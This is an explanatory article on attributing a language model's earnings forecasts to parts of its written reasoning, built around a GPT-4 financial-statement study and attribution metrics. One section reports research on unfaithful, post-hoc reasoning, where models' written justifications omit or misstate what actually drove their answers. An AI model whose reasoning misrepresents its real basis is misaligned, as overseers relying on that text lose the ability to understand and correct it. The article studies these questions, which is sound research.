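# Attributing a Language Model's Forecasts to Parts of Its Written Reasoning

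## What it means to trace a forecast to a piece of text

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. People increasingly ask these models for forecasts, such as whether a company's profits will grow next year. The model usually writes out an analysis before or around its answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. Attribution means trying to assign each part of the reasoning a share of the forecast or of the forecast's accuracy.

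If a model's forecast of higher profits rests on its reading of profit margins, an analyst can check the margins. "Rests on" may mean that the passage about margins helps to predict profits, that the model would have answered differently without the passage, or that the passage accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A study can establish any one of these without establishing the other two.

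### The running case

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the accounts of thousands of companies and asked whether each company's earnings would rise or fall the following year. Their set-up is the running example here. For each company, the model received two documents in a standard layout, with the company's name removed and calendar dates replaced by relative years (t, t−1).

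One document was a balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. The other was an income statement, which starts with a year's sales and subtracts costs to reach the year's profit. *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), a brochure from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compares the income statement to a flight of stairs, with one deduction at each step down. Dividing the profit by the number of shares gives earnings per share, and the model had to forecast whether that figure would rise or fall.

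The prompt told the model to act as a financial analyst and work in steps. The model had to describe notable changes in the accounts, compute financial ratios (stating each formula first), interpret them, and then combine everything into a forecast of "increase" or "decrease" with a paragraph of justification. The output therefore contains a trend analysis, a ratio analysis and a rationale in addition to the forecast.

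A financial ratio divides one line of the accounts by another, so that companies of different sizes become comparable. Take an invented company with net revenues of $500 million and income from operations of $60 million. The SEC guide defines operating margin as income from operations divided by net revenues:

60 / 500 = 0.12, or 12 percent.

The company keeps 12 cents of each dollar of sales after operating costs, before interest and tax. Suppose that a year earlier it made an operating profit of $36 million on sales of $450 million, a margin of 8 percent. By this measure, the business has become more profitable.

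The current ratio concerns short-term safety. A guide from Maag Library at Youngstown State University gives it as current assets (cash and things the company expects to turn into cash within a year) divided by current liabilities (debts due within a year). With $180 million of the former and $120 million of the latter:

180 / 120 = 1.5.

If the ratio was 2.0 a year ago, the company's cushion has become thinner. The two ratios therefore support different forecasts, and the model has to weigh them. It might write that the wider margin matters more than the thinner cushion, and forecast an increase.

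X stands for the two financial statements, R for the written reasoning, F for the model's forecast, and Y for what actually happened to earnings. The parts of R are R(trend), R(ratio) and R(rationale).

### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

Suppose a model makes forecasts for 100 companies, of which 55 later report higher earnings. The counts below are invented.

| | Earnings rose | Earnings did not rise |
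|---|---|---|
| Forecast "increase" | 35 (true positives, TP) | 18 (false positives, FP) |
| Forecast "decrease" | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 27 (true negatives, TN) |

Accuracy is the share of correct forecasts: (35 + 27) / 100 = 62 percent.

The F1-score, whose name has nothing to do with the letter F for the forecast, combines two other proportions. Precision is the share of "increase" forecasts that came true, 35 / 53 or 66 percent. Recall is the share of actual increases that the model caught, 35 / 55 or 64 percent. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

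F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 70 / 108, or about 65 percent.

That formula leaves out true negatives, so a high F1-score may reflect only a tendency to forecast increases. A rule that says "increase" for every company has an accuracy of 55 percent on these 100 companies but an F1-score of 110 / 155, or 71 percent. Its F1-score is higher than the model's even though its accuracy is lower. In the real cases that Kim and colleagues collected, earnings rose about 55.5 percent of the time, so the same rule would again have an F1-score of about 71 percent.

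AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It applies to methods that give each company a score, such as the probability that its earnings will rise. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen company whose earnings rose has a higher score than a randomly chosen company whose earnings did not, with ties counting as half. If the scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for three companies whose earnings rose, and 0.5 and 0.3 for two whose earnings did not, the company whose earnings rose has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and the rule that treats every company alike gives exactly 0.5.

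### How a forecast comes out of a model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Given everything so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is a product of such steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | X) = P(t₁ | X) × P(t₂ | X, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | X, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

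The forecast is one or a few of the tokens the model generates. Every earlier token is part of the input the model uses to compute it, so written reasoning can affect the forecast. For example, once the model has written "operating margin: 12 percent", it can use that figure in later steps without working it out again. A rationale that comes after the forecast "increase" cannot have caused that forecast, however well it argues for it.

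In each step, the input passes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms long lists of numbers called activations. Later positions in the text can use the activations at earlier positions, but information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that a result from a high layer can return to a low layer only as written text. A sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the written reasoning, which serves as working memory, though a short calculation does not have to. When the model computes F, it still has access to X itself and to the activations from every earlier position, very little of which appears in the written text.

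So X can influence F through the words of R or without passing through them. X can also produce an internal state that shapes both R and F, in which case the reasoning and the forecast will agree even though neither produced the other.

There is good evidence that the unwritten route exists. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, at the last token before the reasoning began. On three of the four tasks, the probe predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUC above 0.9 in all but one case. On logical deduction, the task where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer while writing. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja,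 Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the answer could be read from the activations well before the text gave it, while in other cases the text and the internal signal developed together.

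However, an answer that a probe can read from a model's activations is not necessarily the model's final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested probes on a synthetic puzzle at the token just before the model named a wrong candidate. In one model, the probe identified the name about to appear 96.6 percent of the time and the eventual answer 22.1 percent of the time, barely above the chance rate of 18.6 percent. A probe in the middle of the reasoning may therefore pick up the next word rather than the conclusion. With a different model, task and probe, the eventual answer was easier to read than the next word, so neither result generalises. This objection applies less to the findings of Cox and colleagues, because their probe read the activations before any reasoning and because they also intervened on the activations. Pushing them along the probe's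 direction flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

But a model sometimes does need the written reasoning. On the same puzzle, the Llama model that Han and colleagues tested scored 17.8 percent, about chance, when it had to answer immediately and 51.1 percent when it reasoned in writing first. All of these results come from questions whose answers were already fixed, and earnings forecasts may behave differently. Still, they are enough to rule out assuming by default that the text matters or that it doesn't.

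### Three questions about one passage

The passage R(ratio) will do as the example.

*Does it predict the outcome?* The passage R(ratio) carries predictive signal if knowing it improves a prediction of Y for companies the predictor has not met before, meaning that P(Y | R(ratio)) differs from P(Y). A stricter version requires the passage to add to other information Z, such as the trend analysis or the raw accounts, so that P(Y | R(ratio), Z) differs from P(Y | Z). Either version can be tested on many finished texts and the outcomes that followed, without running the language model again.

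The causal influence of the passage R(ratio) is how much the forecast F changes when a researcher alters the passage and keeps X fixed. If the model forecasts "increase" with probability 0.80 when the passage is in place and 0.50 when it is deleted, the passage's influence relative to deletion is 0.30. The number could be quite different if the researcher instead swapped in a passage with the opposite message. It could also depend on whether the researcher holds the text that follows fixed or lets the model write it afresh (resampling). The measure doesn't use the outcome Y, so a passage can have a large influence on a forecast that turns out wrong.

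A piece of text is faithful if it truthfully describes how the forecast arose. "The operating margin is 12 percent" is a statement about the company, and its truth doesn't depend on what happened in the model. "Earnings should rise because the margin has widened" also gives a reason for the forecast. Read as a report on the model, it has testable consequences. The forecast should be less favourable when the model is given accounts in which the margin has not widened, and no unmentioned factor should turn out to explain the forecast instead. Testing this requires some knowledge of the model's process from outside the text.

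### How the answers come apart

Suppose first that the model's activations already favour "increase" by the time it has read the accounts, because sales have grown. It then writes a correct ratio analysis that notes the wider margin. If wider margins do tend to precede higher earnings, a predictor trained on such passages will predict the outcome Y well. But the passage had no effect on the model's forecast F, which stays at a probability of 0.80 when the passage is deleted.

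Something like the second half of this story happens in practice. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with an ellipsis, 18 of their 20 combinations of model and task had the answer flip in at most 20 percent of cases.

Suppose that the trend analysis sometimes ends with a stock sentence about uncertain economic conditions. The sentence appears by chance in sampling, regardless of the company, and when it does, the model leans towards "decrease". Deleting it changes the forecast, so it has causal influence, but it carries no information about Y. The closest real parallel is another intervention by Cox and colleagues, who replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that contained a deliberate mistake and implied the opposite answer. This flipped more than half of every model's answers on a task about spotting anachronisms, where the models' own reasoning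 contributed least to accuracy, so text that a model does not need can still mislead it.

The hardest case to detect is a passage that passes both tests but misdescribes how the model reached its forecast. Suppose that large companies see their earnings rise more often than small ones, and that large size, visible in the balance sheet, makes the model write favourably about whichever ratio looks best. For our company, it writes that a 12 percent margin shows strength and that earnings should therefore rise, without mentioning size. The favourable tone predicts Y because it tracks size. It also affects F, since the forecast is less confident without the passage. But the margin was not the reason for the forecast, because if it had been 8 percent, the model would have praised some other ratio and made the same forecast.

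Models can write in this way. In one example, Cox and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards "yes" on a question about sport, which led it to assert that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and to answer accordingly. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that when their interventions changed a model's choice, the reasoning often justified the new choice. In both studies, the researchers' intervention caused the change, but the written reasoning did not mention it. These results don't show how often ordinary forecasts come with reasoning of this sort.

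### Attribution to the input and attribution to generated text

Most older work on explaining language models attributes an output to parts of the *input*. It tries to identify, for example, which words of a film review made a classifier call it negative, or which lines of the accounts led to the forecast "increase". The result is often a heat-map that scores each word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe the usual test of such a heat-map, called erasure. Deleting the parts that the heat-map ranks highest should change the decision, and deleting the lowest-ranked parts should not. Such methods rely on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption but do not endorse it.

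That assumption is worse for written reasoning, because the model produced R itself from X, and each part of R from the parts before it. If R(ratio) takes up a point from R(trend), deleting R(trend) leaves that point in R(ratio). If the model still has X, deleting the ratio analysis removes a worked calculation and an interpretation but no facts about the company, because every correct figure in the analysis follows from the accounts. A small loss of accuracy after deletion may mean only that another passage repeats the same point.

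### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process behind the model's decision. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she believes is the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind she could receive.

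In the earnings case, the prompt asked for the steps that human analysts follow, so the text was likely to read like an analyst's work. This resemblance is evidence that the model followed the format, but it provides little evidence about what produced the forecast.

A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight would misrepresent what influenced the model's output. In the notation above, an explanation can carry plenty of information about whether F will match Y and still contain nothing true about where F came from.

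For this reason they advise against using correct answers to judge faithfulness, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one, and its explanation may be truthful. They also think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. They consider a yes-or-no verdict unproductive, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counter-example. A model's written reasoning might describe its forecasts well for steady, profitable companies and badly for loss-making ones, and an average over both would hide the difference.

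## Predicting earnings from the text GPT-4 wrote

Kim and colleagues claim that the predictive information in a language model's earnings forecasts comes from ratio analysis. They turned GPT-4's written reasoning into lists of numbers and trained a second, much smaller model to predict earnings from those numbers. They then repeated this, leaving out one part of the reasoning each time. The small model lost the most accuracy without the ratio analysis. This tests whether the text predicts the outcome Y, but Kim and colleagues also treat the text as the source of GPT-4's own forecasts, which is a claim about causal influence.

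An author withdrew the study from arXiv, a public repository for research papers, on 20 February 2025. SUERF, an association of central bankers, financial practitioners and academics, had published a short version with the same headline accuracies, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis*. SUERF says on its website that it has temporarily withdrawn this version at the author's request and will probably repost it after revision. No fuller explanation, revised version or independent replication of the text test appears to be public. The results are therefore provisional, though a withdrawal for revision doesn't show that they are wrong.

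### The forecasts

The accounts came from Compustat, a commercial database. Kim and colleagues kept companies with a financial year ending on 31 December, assets of more than $1 million and a share price above $1, and dropped any balance sheet that did not balance. That left 150,678 firm-years (one company in one year) from 15,401 companies between 1968 and 2021. For each firm-year, GPT-4 received two years of balance sheets and three years of income statements, but no text from the company.

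With the stepwise prompt, which produced the trend analysis, ratio analysis and rationale, GPT-4 chose the ratios itself. It also had to predict the size of the change in earnings and state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4 received the same accounts and had to predict only the direction of earnings.

For the comparison with human analysts, the researchers used 39,533 firm-years from 1983 onwards for which at least three analysts had published forecasts. They counted the median forecast as "increase" if it was higher than the earnings the company had just reported. The rows for a rule that always answers "increase" are calculated from the shares of actual increases that the paper reports, and are not in the paper itself.

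| Method | Accuracy | F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies with analysts (39,533 firm-years)** | | |
| Analysts, within one month of the last results | 52.71% | 54.48% |
| Analysts, about six months later | 56.68% | 56.85% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.33% | 54.52% |
| GPT-4, stepwise prompt | 60.35% | 60.90% |
| Always "increase" (calculated) | 56.3% | 72.0% |
| **All companies (150,678 firm-years)** | | |
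| Logistic regression on 59 accounting variables | 52.94% | 57.23% |
| Neural network on the same 59 variables | 60.45% | 61.62% |
| GPT-4, stepwise prompt | 60.31% | 63.45% |
| Always "increase" (calculated) | 55.5% | 71.4% |

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. A neural network can also model interactions between inputs, which apparently matters a good deal for predicting earnings. GPT-4 did about as well as the network, although nobody had trained it for this task.

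Analysts are a weak benchmark in this table because their early forecasts were right less often than a rule that always answers "increase". GPT-4 beat the analysts by more than 7 percentage points and the rule by about 4. The analysts may have done poorly partly because they forecast an amount per share, usually on an adjusted definition of earnings, which the researchers converted into a direction and compared with the change in official earnings. Adjusted and official earnings moved in opposite directions in about 12 percent of cases.

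The stepwise prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 8 points over the simple one, which suggests that writing an analysis improved the forecasts. This is the closest the paper gets to a causal test, because no other result in it comes from changing what the model wrote. But the stepwise prompt added trends, ratios, interpretation and a synthesis together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratios. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which elements of the prompt matter, and they propose an experiment to vary them separately. The steps don't help every model. On a random fifth of the sample, GPT-3.5 reached only 52.29 percent accuracy with the same stepwise prompt, against 61.05 percent for GPT-4 and 59.15 percent for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

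GPT-4 could in principle have memorized what happened to some of these companies. Kim and colleagues ran tests that they believe rule this out, then analyzed the text GPT-4 wrote.

### From paragraphs to 768 numbers

A neural network needs numbers as input, so the researchers used BERT to convert GPT-4's text into embeddings, which here are lists of 768 numbers. BERT is an older and smaller language model that does not generate text. Passages with similar wording or content tend to have similar embeddings. BERT can process at most 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers split longer texts into chunks and averaged the chunks' embeddings.

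They then trained a neural network, called the text network in the rest of this section, on these embeddings. The 768 numbers in each embedding pass through a layer of 256 units and then a layer of 64. The network outputs one value for "increase" and one for "decrease", and the larger value determines the forecast. They trained it to predict whether earnings actually rose or fell rather than to reproduce GPT-4's forecast.

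The researchers retrained the network for each test year, using only the texts and outcomes of the previous five years. To forecast from the accounts of 1990, for example, they trained it on 1985 to 1989, and for 1991 they trained it on 1986 to 1990. The data covered an average of about 2,800 firms a year, so each round had roughly 14,000 training examples. Memorising these examples would not improve the network's forecasts for the test year.

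The researchers next trained separate versions that left out the trend analysis, the ratio analysis or the rationale. They also built versions that combined the embeddings with figures from the balance sheet and income statement.

| Text given to the network | Accuracy, text only | AUC, text only | Accuracy, text and accounts | AUC, text and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 58.95% | 64.22% | 63.16% | 65.90% |
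| Without trend analysis | 57.11% | 63.81% | 62.51% | 65.50% |
| Without ratio analysis | 55.65% | 61.89% | 61.77% | 63.16% |
| Without rationale | 58.88% | 64.16% | 62.95% | 65.59% |
| No text | – | – | 60.12% | 59.13% |

Leaving out the ratio analysis lowered the text network's accuracy by 3.3 points, leaving out the trend analysis lowered it by 1.8 points, and leaving out the rationale made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues conclude that the ratio analysis adds the most information and that the rationale adds nothing beyond the other two parts. The three parts rank in the same order in every column of the table, which supports this conclusion.

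The size of the effect is less stable. When the network also had the accounts, leaving out the ratio analysis lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, less than half the drop without them. That makes sense if the ratio analysis partly supplied the content of the accounts in a form the network could use. But AUC fell slightly more with the accounts (2.7 points) than without them (2.3 points), so the two measures support different conclusions about whether the accounts can replace the ratio analysis.

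The paper also counts the most common phrases in GPT-4's text. "Operating margin" comes up most often in the ratio analyses, followed by terms for efficiency, such as asset turnover, and for short-term safety, such as the current ratio. These counts can't show which ratio helped the network, because the network received one embedding for the calculations and their interpretation together.

### Comparing the scores with a constant answer

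The following checks use the paper's published figures, but Kim and colleagues do not make them.

To compare the text network's F1-score with that of the rule that always answers "increase", one has to know whether the paper calculated F1 for increases or for decreases. Let p be the share of companies whose earnings rose and q the share for which a method forecast an increase. The definition of F1 can then be rearranged as

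F1 = 1 − (1 − accuracy) / (p + q).

For GPT-4 on the full sample, accuracy is 0.6031, p is 0.555 and q is 0.530. The formula gives

1 − 0.3969 / 1.085 = 0.634,

which is almost exactly the published 63.45 percent. If the paper had scored decreases instead, the result would be about 57 percent. So F1 here refers to increases.

The text network's F1-score with all three parts was 65.26 percent, which Kim and colleagues point out is the highest of all their methods at that stage. But the rule that always answers "increase" scores about 6 points higher, so the network's F1-score is little evidence that the text is informative.

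The text network does better on accuracy, beating the constant rule by about 3.5 points. Without the ratio analysis, that lead almost disappears (55.65 percent against 55.5 percent). These comparisons assume that increases were as common in the text test as in the full sample. The paper does not report the share for the text test, which must have excluded the earliest years because they lack five previous years of training data.

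The network without the ratio analysis reached an AUC of 61.89 percent, against 50 percent for a constant rule, even though its yes-or-no forecasts were hardly more accurate than a constant answer. The trend analysis and rationale must therefore contain some predictive signal. Measured by AUC, which Kim and colleagues prefer, the ratio analysis accounts for a modest part of the text's predictive power.

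### Whether the network copied GPT-4's answer

The text network might predict earnings by copying GPT-4's forecast rather than using its analysis. Suppose the rationale ends by saying that earnings will probably increase. GPT-4's forecasts are right about 60 percent of the time, so a network that copied the forecast from such sentences would be right about as often, even if it ignored every ratio in the text. This is label leakage, in which a passage helps a predictor because it reveals the model's answer.

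Kim and colleagues report a figure that seems to fit this explanation. In a result that they mention without a table, the text network's forecasts and GPT-4's had a correlation of 94 percent. They take this to mean that both draw largely on the same information, and in the introduction they conclude that the written reasoning is "responsible for the model's superior performance". If both methods forecast an increase for 53 percent of companies, a correlation of 0.94 means that they disagree in only

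2 × 0.53 × 0.47 × (1 − 0.94) = 0.03,

or 3 percent of cases. That is very close agreement. In the smaller sample, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave opposite forecasts about 6 percent of the time.

We would expect such close agreement if the network were copying, if GPT-4 based its forecasts on the analysis and the network learned to weigh that analysis in the same way, or if the accounts shaped the forecast and the text separately. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the correlation alone.

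It also doesn't fit the other numbers. Putting the text network's accuracy and F1-score into the formula above gives a q of about 0.63, which means the network forecast an increase for about 63 percent of companies, while GPT-4 did so for 53 percent. The two must then have disagreed on at least 10 percent of companies, and the correlation between their yes-or-no forecasts could not have been above about 0.82. Perhaps the researchers correlated something else, such as the network's probabilities, or used a different set of companies.

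This calculation is also uncertain. The formula reproduces GPT-4's full-sample score, but for the other seven methods where a check is possible, it gives an F1-score 1.6 to 4 points higher than published. If the text network's published F1-score is too low in the same way, its share of "increase" forecasts was even higher than 63 percent, which makes the conflict worse.

Other figures in the paper do not match either. In the appendix's year-by-year comparison, GPT-4 is more accurate than a neural network in all 54 years, by 0.86 points on average. Yet over the whole sample, the network that uses 59 variables is slightly more accurate than GPT-4. Both results can't be true of the same network and the same companies. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a different network in the appendix, and nothing connects these mismatches with the withdrawal. But they are a reason not to rely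 much on differences of a point or two.

Comparing the text network with a program that simply repeats GPT-4's forecast helps to judge how much the text contains besides the answer. The program would be 60.31 percent accurate, while the network was 58.95 percent accurate. The network would therefore have been more accurate if it had used only the one word that gives the forecast, rather than the entire analysis.

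The result is reversed for AUC, where the text network does better than GPT-4's own answer. For yes-or-no forecasts, AUC is the average of two proportions: the share of actual increases that the method predicted and the share of other companies that it classified correctly. For GPT-4 these are about 62 and 58 percent, so repeating its answer would give an AUC of about 60 percent. The text network reached 64.22 percent, so its probabilities seem to separate companies that received the same one-word answer from GPT-4.

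This is plausible, because the text can show how strong a case is. GPT-4's stated confidence is consistent with this. Its forecasts were right 62.44 percent of the time in the most confident quarter of cases and 59.86 percent of the time in the least confident quarter. A rationale full of qualifications may also be a sign that a forecast is doubtful.

The comparison with AUC calls for some caution, however. For the network that used only the accounts, the same calculation gives an AUC of about 60 percent for its yes-or-no forecasts, but the paper reports 59.13 percent for its full probabilities, which would normally do better than the yes-or-no forecasts made from them. The researchers trained a new network for every year, and combining probabilities from dozens of networks into one ranking may have lowered the figure. This makes the 5-point gap between the text network and the accounts-only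 network look less reliable.

The combined version has a related problem. Adding the text to the accounts raised accuracy from 60.12 to 63.16 percent, and Kim and colleagues see this as evidence that the written analysis adds something the numbers lack. But the text may have contributed mainly GPT-4's answer. In a separate regression, they predicted actual increases from both GPT-4's answer and the forecast of the network on 59 variables, and both helped. The coefficient on GPT-4's answer was only slightly lower than when they used it alone (0.170 versus 0.181), while the coefficient on the network's forecast was much lower (0.053 versus 0.150). The answer by itself therefore adds information to a numerical model. The paper does not test whether the text improves a network trained on the accounts plus GPT-4's answer, which would show what the analysis adds.

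### Why the text without ratios did so badly

The paper's own results count against the copying explanation. The rationale is the part most likely to reveal the forecast, so if the text network had mainly been copying the answer from it, leaving out the rationale should have lowered accuracy and leaving out the ratio analysis should hardly have mattered. Instead, leaving out the ratio analysis lowered accuracy and leaving out the rationale hardly mattered. Without the ratio analysis, the network was right only 55.65 percent of the time, even though the text still contained GPT-4's justification for a forecast that is right 60 percent of the time.

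The most likely explanation is that the embedding largely lost the direction of GPT-4's forecast. "Earnings are likely to increase" and "earnings are likely to decrease" differ by one word, and in a long paragraph about margins, debt and growth, that word may have little effect on the embedding's 768 numbers. The researchers describe using BERT without extra training to make it sensitive to a forecast's direction. The text network then had to learn to detect this faint difference by training on actual earnings, which did not match GPT-4's forecast 40 percent of the time.

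Averaging can make the loss worse. If an output fills four chunks, three of ratio analysis and one of rationale, the rationale accounts for only a quarter of the averaged embedding. The ratio analysis would then seem important partly because it is long. How far this applies depends on whether the researchers embedded the three parts separately or embedded the remaining text as a whole, which is unclear from their description.

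It is also possible that the rationale didn't state the forecast. The prompt asked for both a forecast and a paragraph explaining it. If the researchers separated the two before computing the embeddings, the paragraph may have argued for the forecast without stating it. A human reader could usually still tell which forecast the paragraph supported, so separating them would make the answer harder to find but probably wouldn't hide it.

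The ratio analysis might also reveal the forecast, because it includes GPT-4's interpretation of the ratios. A sentence such as "the wider margin points to continued growth" is close to a forecast. If the ratio analysis already contains GPT-4's conclusion, leaving out the rationale would not reduce the network's accuracy. That accuracy could then come mostly from GPT-4's general optimism or pessimism about the company rather than from the ratios themselves.

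This is more likely because BERT breaks a figure such as 0.127 into fragments and has no direct representation of its size. The words around a ratio ("strong", "declining", "a cause for concern") should be preserved better in the conversion than the ratio itself. GPT-4's calculations might also be wrong. *Caution Ahead* (2025), a paper from the University of Chicago's business school, where Kim and colleagues also worked, reports that language models show "extremely poor numerical reasoning" and attributes much of their apparent success in finance to modelling artefacts. Its warning is general, and it does not replicate the earnings study. But if the warning applies to GPT-4's ratios, the useful part of the ratio analysis would be its judgments, and some of those would be based on wrong figures.

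The paper gives no standard errors for the differences between the versions of the text network, and chance is harder to rule out than the sample of 150,678 firm-years suggests. The firm-years aren't independent, because a recession or an oil shock affects many companies at once. The margin of error on an accuracy is therefore larger than the fraction of a percentage point it would be with independent data. GPT-4's accuracy was 73 percent for 1972 and 49 percent for 2009, so a method's average depends heavily on a few dozen years. Training adds some randomness too, because two networks trained on the same data can end up with different weights. A loss of 3.3 points that also appears in the AUC is probably real, but the 0.07-point difference for the rationale can't be distinguished from zero.

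So the ratio analysis was the most useful part of GPT-4's text for this network, given this way of converting the text into numbers. This result doesn't show whether the predictive signal came from the ratios or from GPT-4's opinion of them. It also doesn't measure how the forecast F would have changed if GPT-4 had written a different ratio analysis.

### A harder test on Japanese companies

Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025) set a similar task with Japanese annual reports in *EDINET-Bench*, and the forecasts were much less impressive. They chose 1,000 companies at random and took one pair of consecutive years from each. A model had to forecast from the earlier year's report whether profit would rise the following year. The test set contained the reports of 451 companies, from financial years that began after 1 January 2020. They used the other 549 companies to train conventional methods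 such as logistic regression.

Sugiura and colleagues tested ten language models without further training, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models either a summary of key figures, the full financial statements, or the statements with the report's written sections. Even the best models were only marginally better than logistic regression, and the researchers conclude that simply giving a model an annual report is not enough. In the American study, GPT-4 had beaten logistic regression by more than 7 points.

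The constant rule is a strong baseline here too. Profit rose for 294 of the 451 test companies, so always answering "increase" would be right 65 percent of the time. In the training data, the share was only 54 percent. A conventional model trained on those earlier years would predict fewer increases than the test set contains, which makes it a rather easy baseline for a language model to beat.

These results don't contradict the finding about ratio analysis, because Sugiura and colleagues didn't test the text that the models wrote. The written sections in their experiment came from the companies and were part of the input X. Their prompt also didn't instruct the model to work through trends and ratios. It told the model that it was a financial analyst and asked for a forecast, a probability and then some reasoning. If a model produced its output in that order, the reasoning came too late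 to affect the forecast, except in models that reason before they start their answer. Their prompt was closer to the simple prompt, with which GPT-4 scored 52 percent, than to the stepwise prompt, with which it scored 60 percent.

Differences in accounting rules, period and sample size could also explain the gap. Sugiura and colleagues point out that the American study used proprietary data and that its evaluation code is not public. They have released their own data and code, so other researchers could run the stepwise prompt on the Japanese reports and repeat the text test, adding GPT-4's one-word answer as a separate input.

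## Measuring what one part of the text adds

GPT-4 wrote its analyses from anonymized financial accounts, so they contain no facts about a company that the accounts lack. Yet adding the analyses to the accounts raised the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' neural network from 60.12 to 63.16 percent. To interpret this gain, or the loss when one part of an analysis is removed, we need to know what such a test measures.

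### How a text can help without adding information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about the outcome Y is its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

summed over the possible outcomes. Earnings rose in 55.5 percent of cases, which gives 0.99 bits, almost as much as a coin toss (1 bit). The mutual information I(R; Y) is the amount by which knowing the written reasoning R reduces this uncertainty. For someone who already has the accounts X, the relevant quantity is

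I(R; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R).

This is zero for any text that a fixed model generates from X. The text depends only on X and possibly on random token choices, which are unrelated to the company's future. Someone who had worked out everything X implies about Y would therefore learn nothing more about Y from R. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on data can increase the data's information about something else. It holds even if the model remembers the company's later results, because its memory is part of the fixed rule that turns X into R.

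The theorem assumes a forecaster who can carry out any computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces this forecaster with a limited one. Its example is intercepted messages in code. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the coded messages contain as much information about an opponent's plans as the decoded ones, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

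Xu and colleagues choose a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain design. They define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that predictors in V can approach:

H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](Y)], over all f in V.

Here f[R](Y) is the probability that the predictor f, given the text R, assigned to what actually happened. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in this loss:

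I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

The set V of allowed predictors must include some that ignore their input, so that more input can't make the best predictor worse. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, for example by decoding a message.

Suppose that a company's earnings rise exactly when its margin and debt moved in the same direction the year before, and that all four combinations of up and down are equally common. A logistic regression that receives the two directions as separate inputs can do no better than forecast 50 percent every time, because neither direction predicts anything alone and the regression can only add their separate effects. The company's accounts therefore contain no usable information for this regression, although they contain 1 bit of Shannon information,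 which fully determines the answer. If a language model writes whether margin and debt moved together, and the regression receives this as a third input, its forecasts become perfect. The text has added 1 bit of usable information and no Shannon information.

GPT-4's text may have helped the small network in the same way. Without it, the network would have to learn from about 14,000 examples to divide one line by another, compare the result with last year's and judge whether the change matters. However, V-information is strictly defined by the best predictor in V, which training on a limited sample may not find. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size and grows with the complexity of V.

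Part of the gain may simply come from information in the accounts that the network didn't receive. The network was given scaled versions of the items in the accounts, while GPT-4 was given the items themselves. If the scaling removed something, such as the company's absolute size, the text could have restored it.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended usable information to cases where the predictor already has a baseline B. One predictor gets B and the text, the other gets B with zeros in place of the text, and the researcher subtracts the second score from the first. The result can differ sharply from a comparison of the text alone with the baseline alone. For the earnings forecasts, the two calculations are

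text alone minus accounts alone: 58.95 − 60.12 = −1.17 points,

text and accounts minus accounts alone: 63.16 − 60.12 = 3.04 points.

A text can leave out much of what the accounts contain and still make usable some information that the network couldn't get from them, so it may be useful even though the first result makes it look worthless. Hewitt and colleagues found something similar in RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. Information about parts of speech seemed to fade in its later layers, but only the portion already available from the individual words was fading.

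Kim and colleagues report accuracy and AUC rather than average log loss, so their gain can't be converted exactly to bits. It must be small, however, because a forecaster who is right 60 percent of the time, and always states a probability of 60 percent, still faces 0.97 bits of uncertainty. That is 0.02 bits less than someone who knows only the average faces.

### When parts overlap

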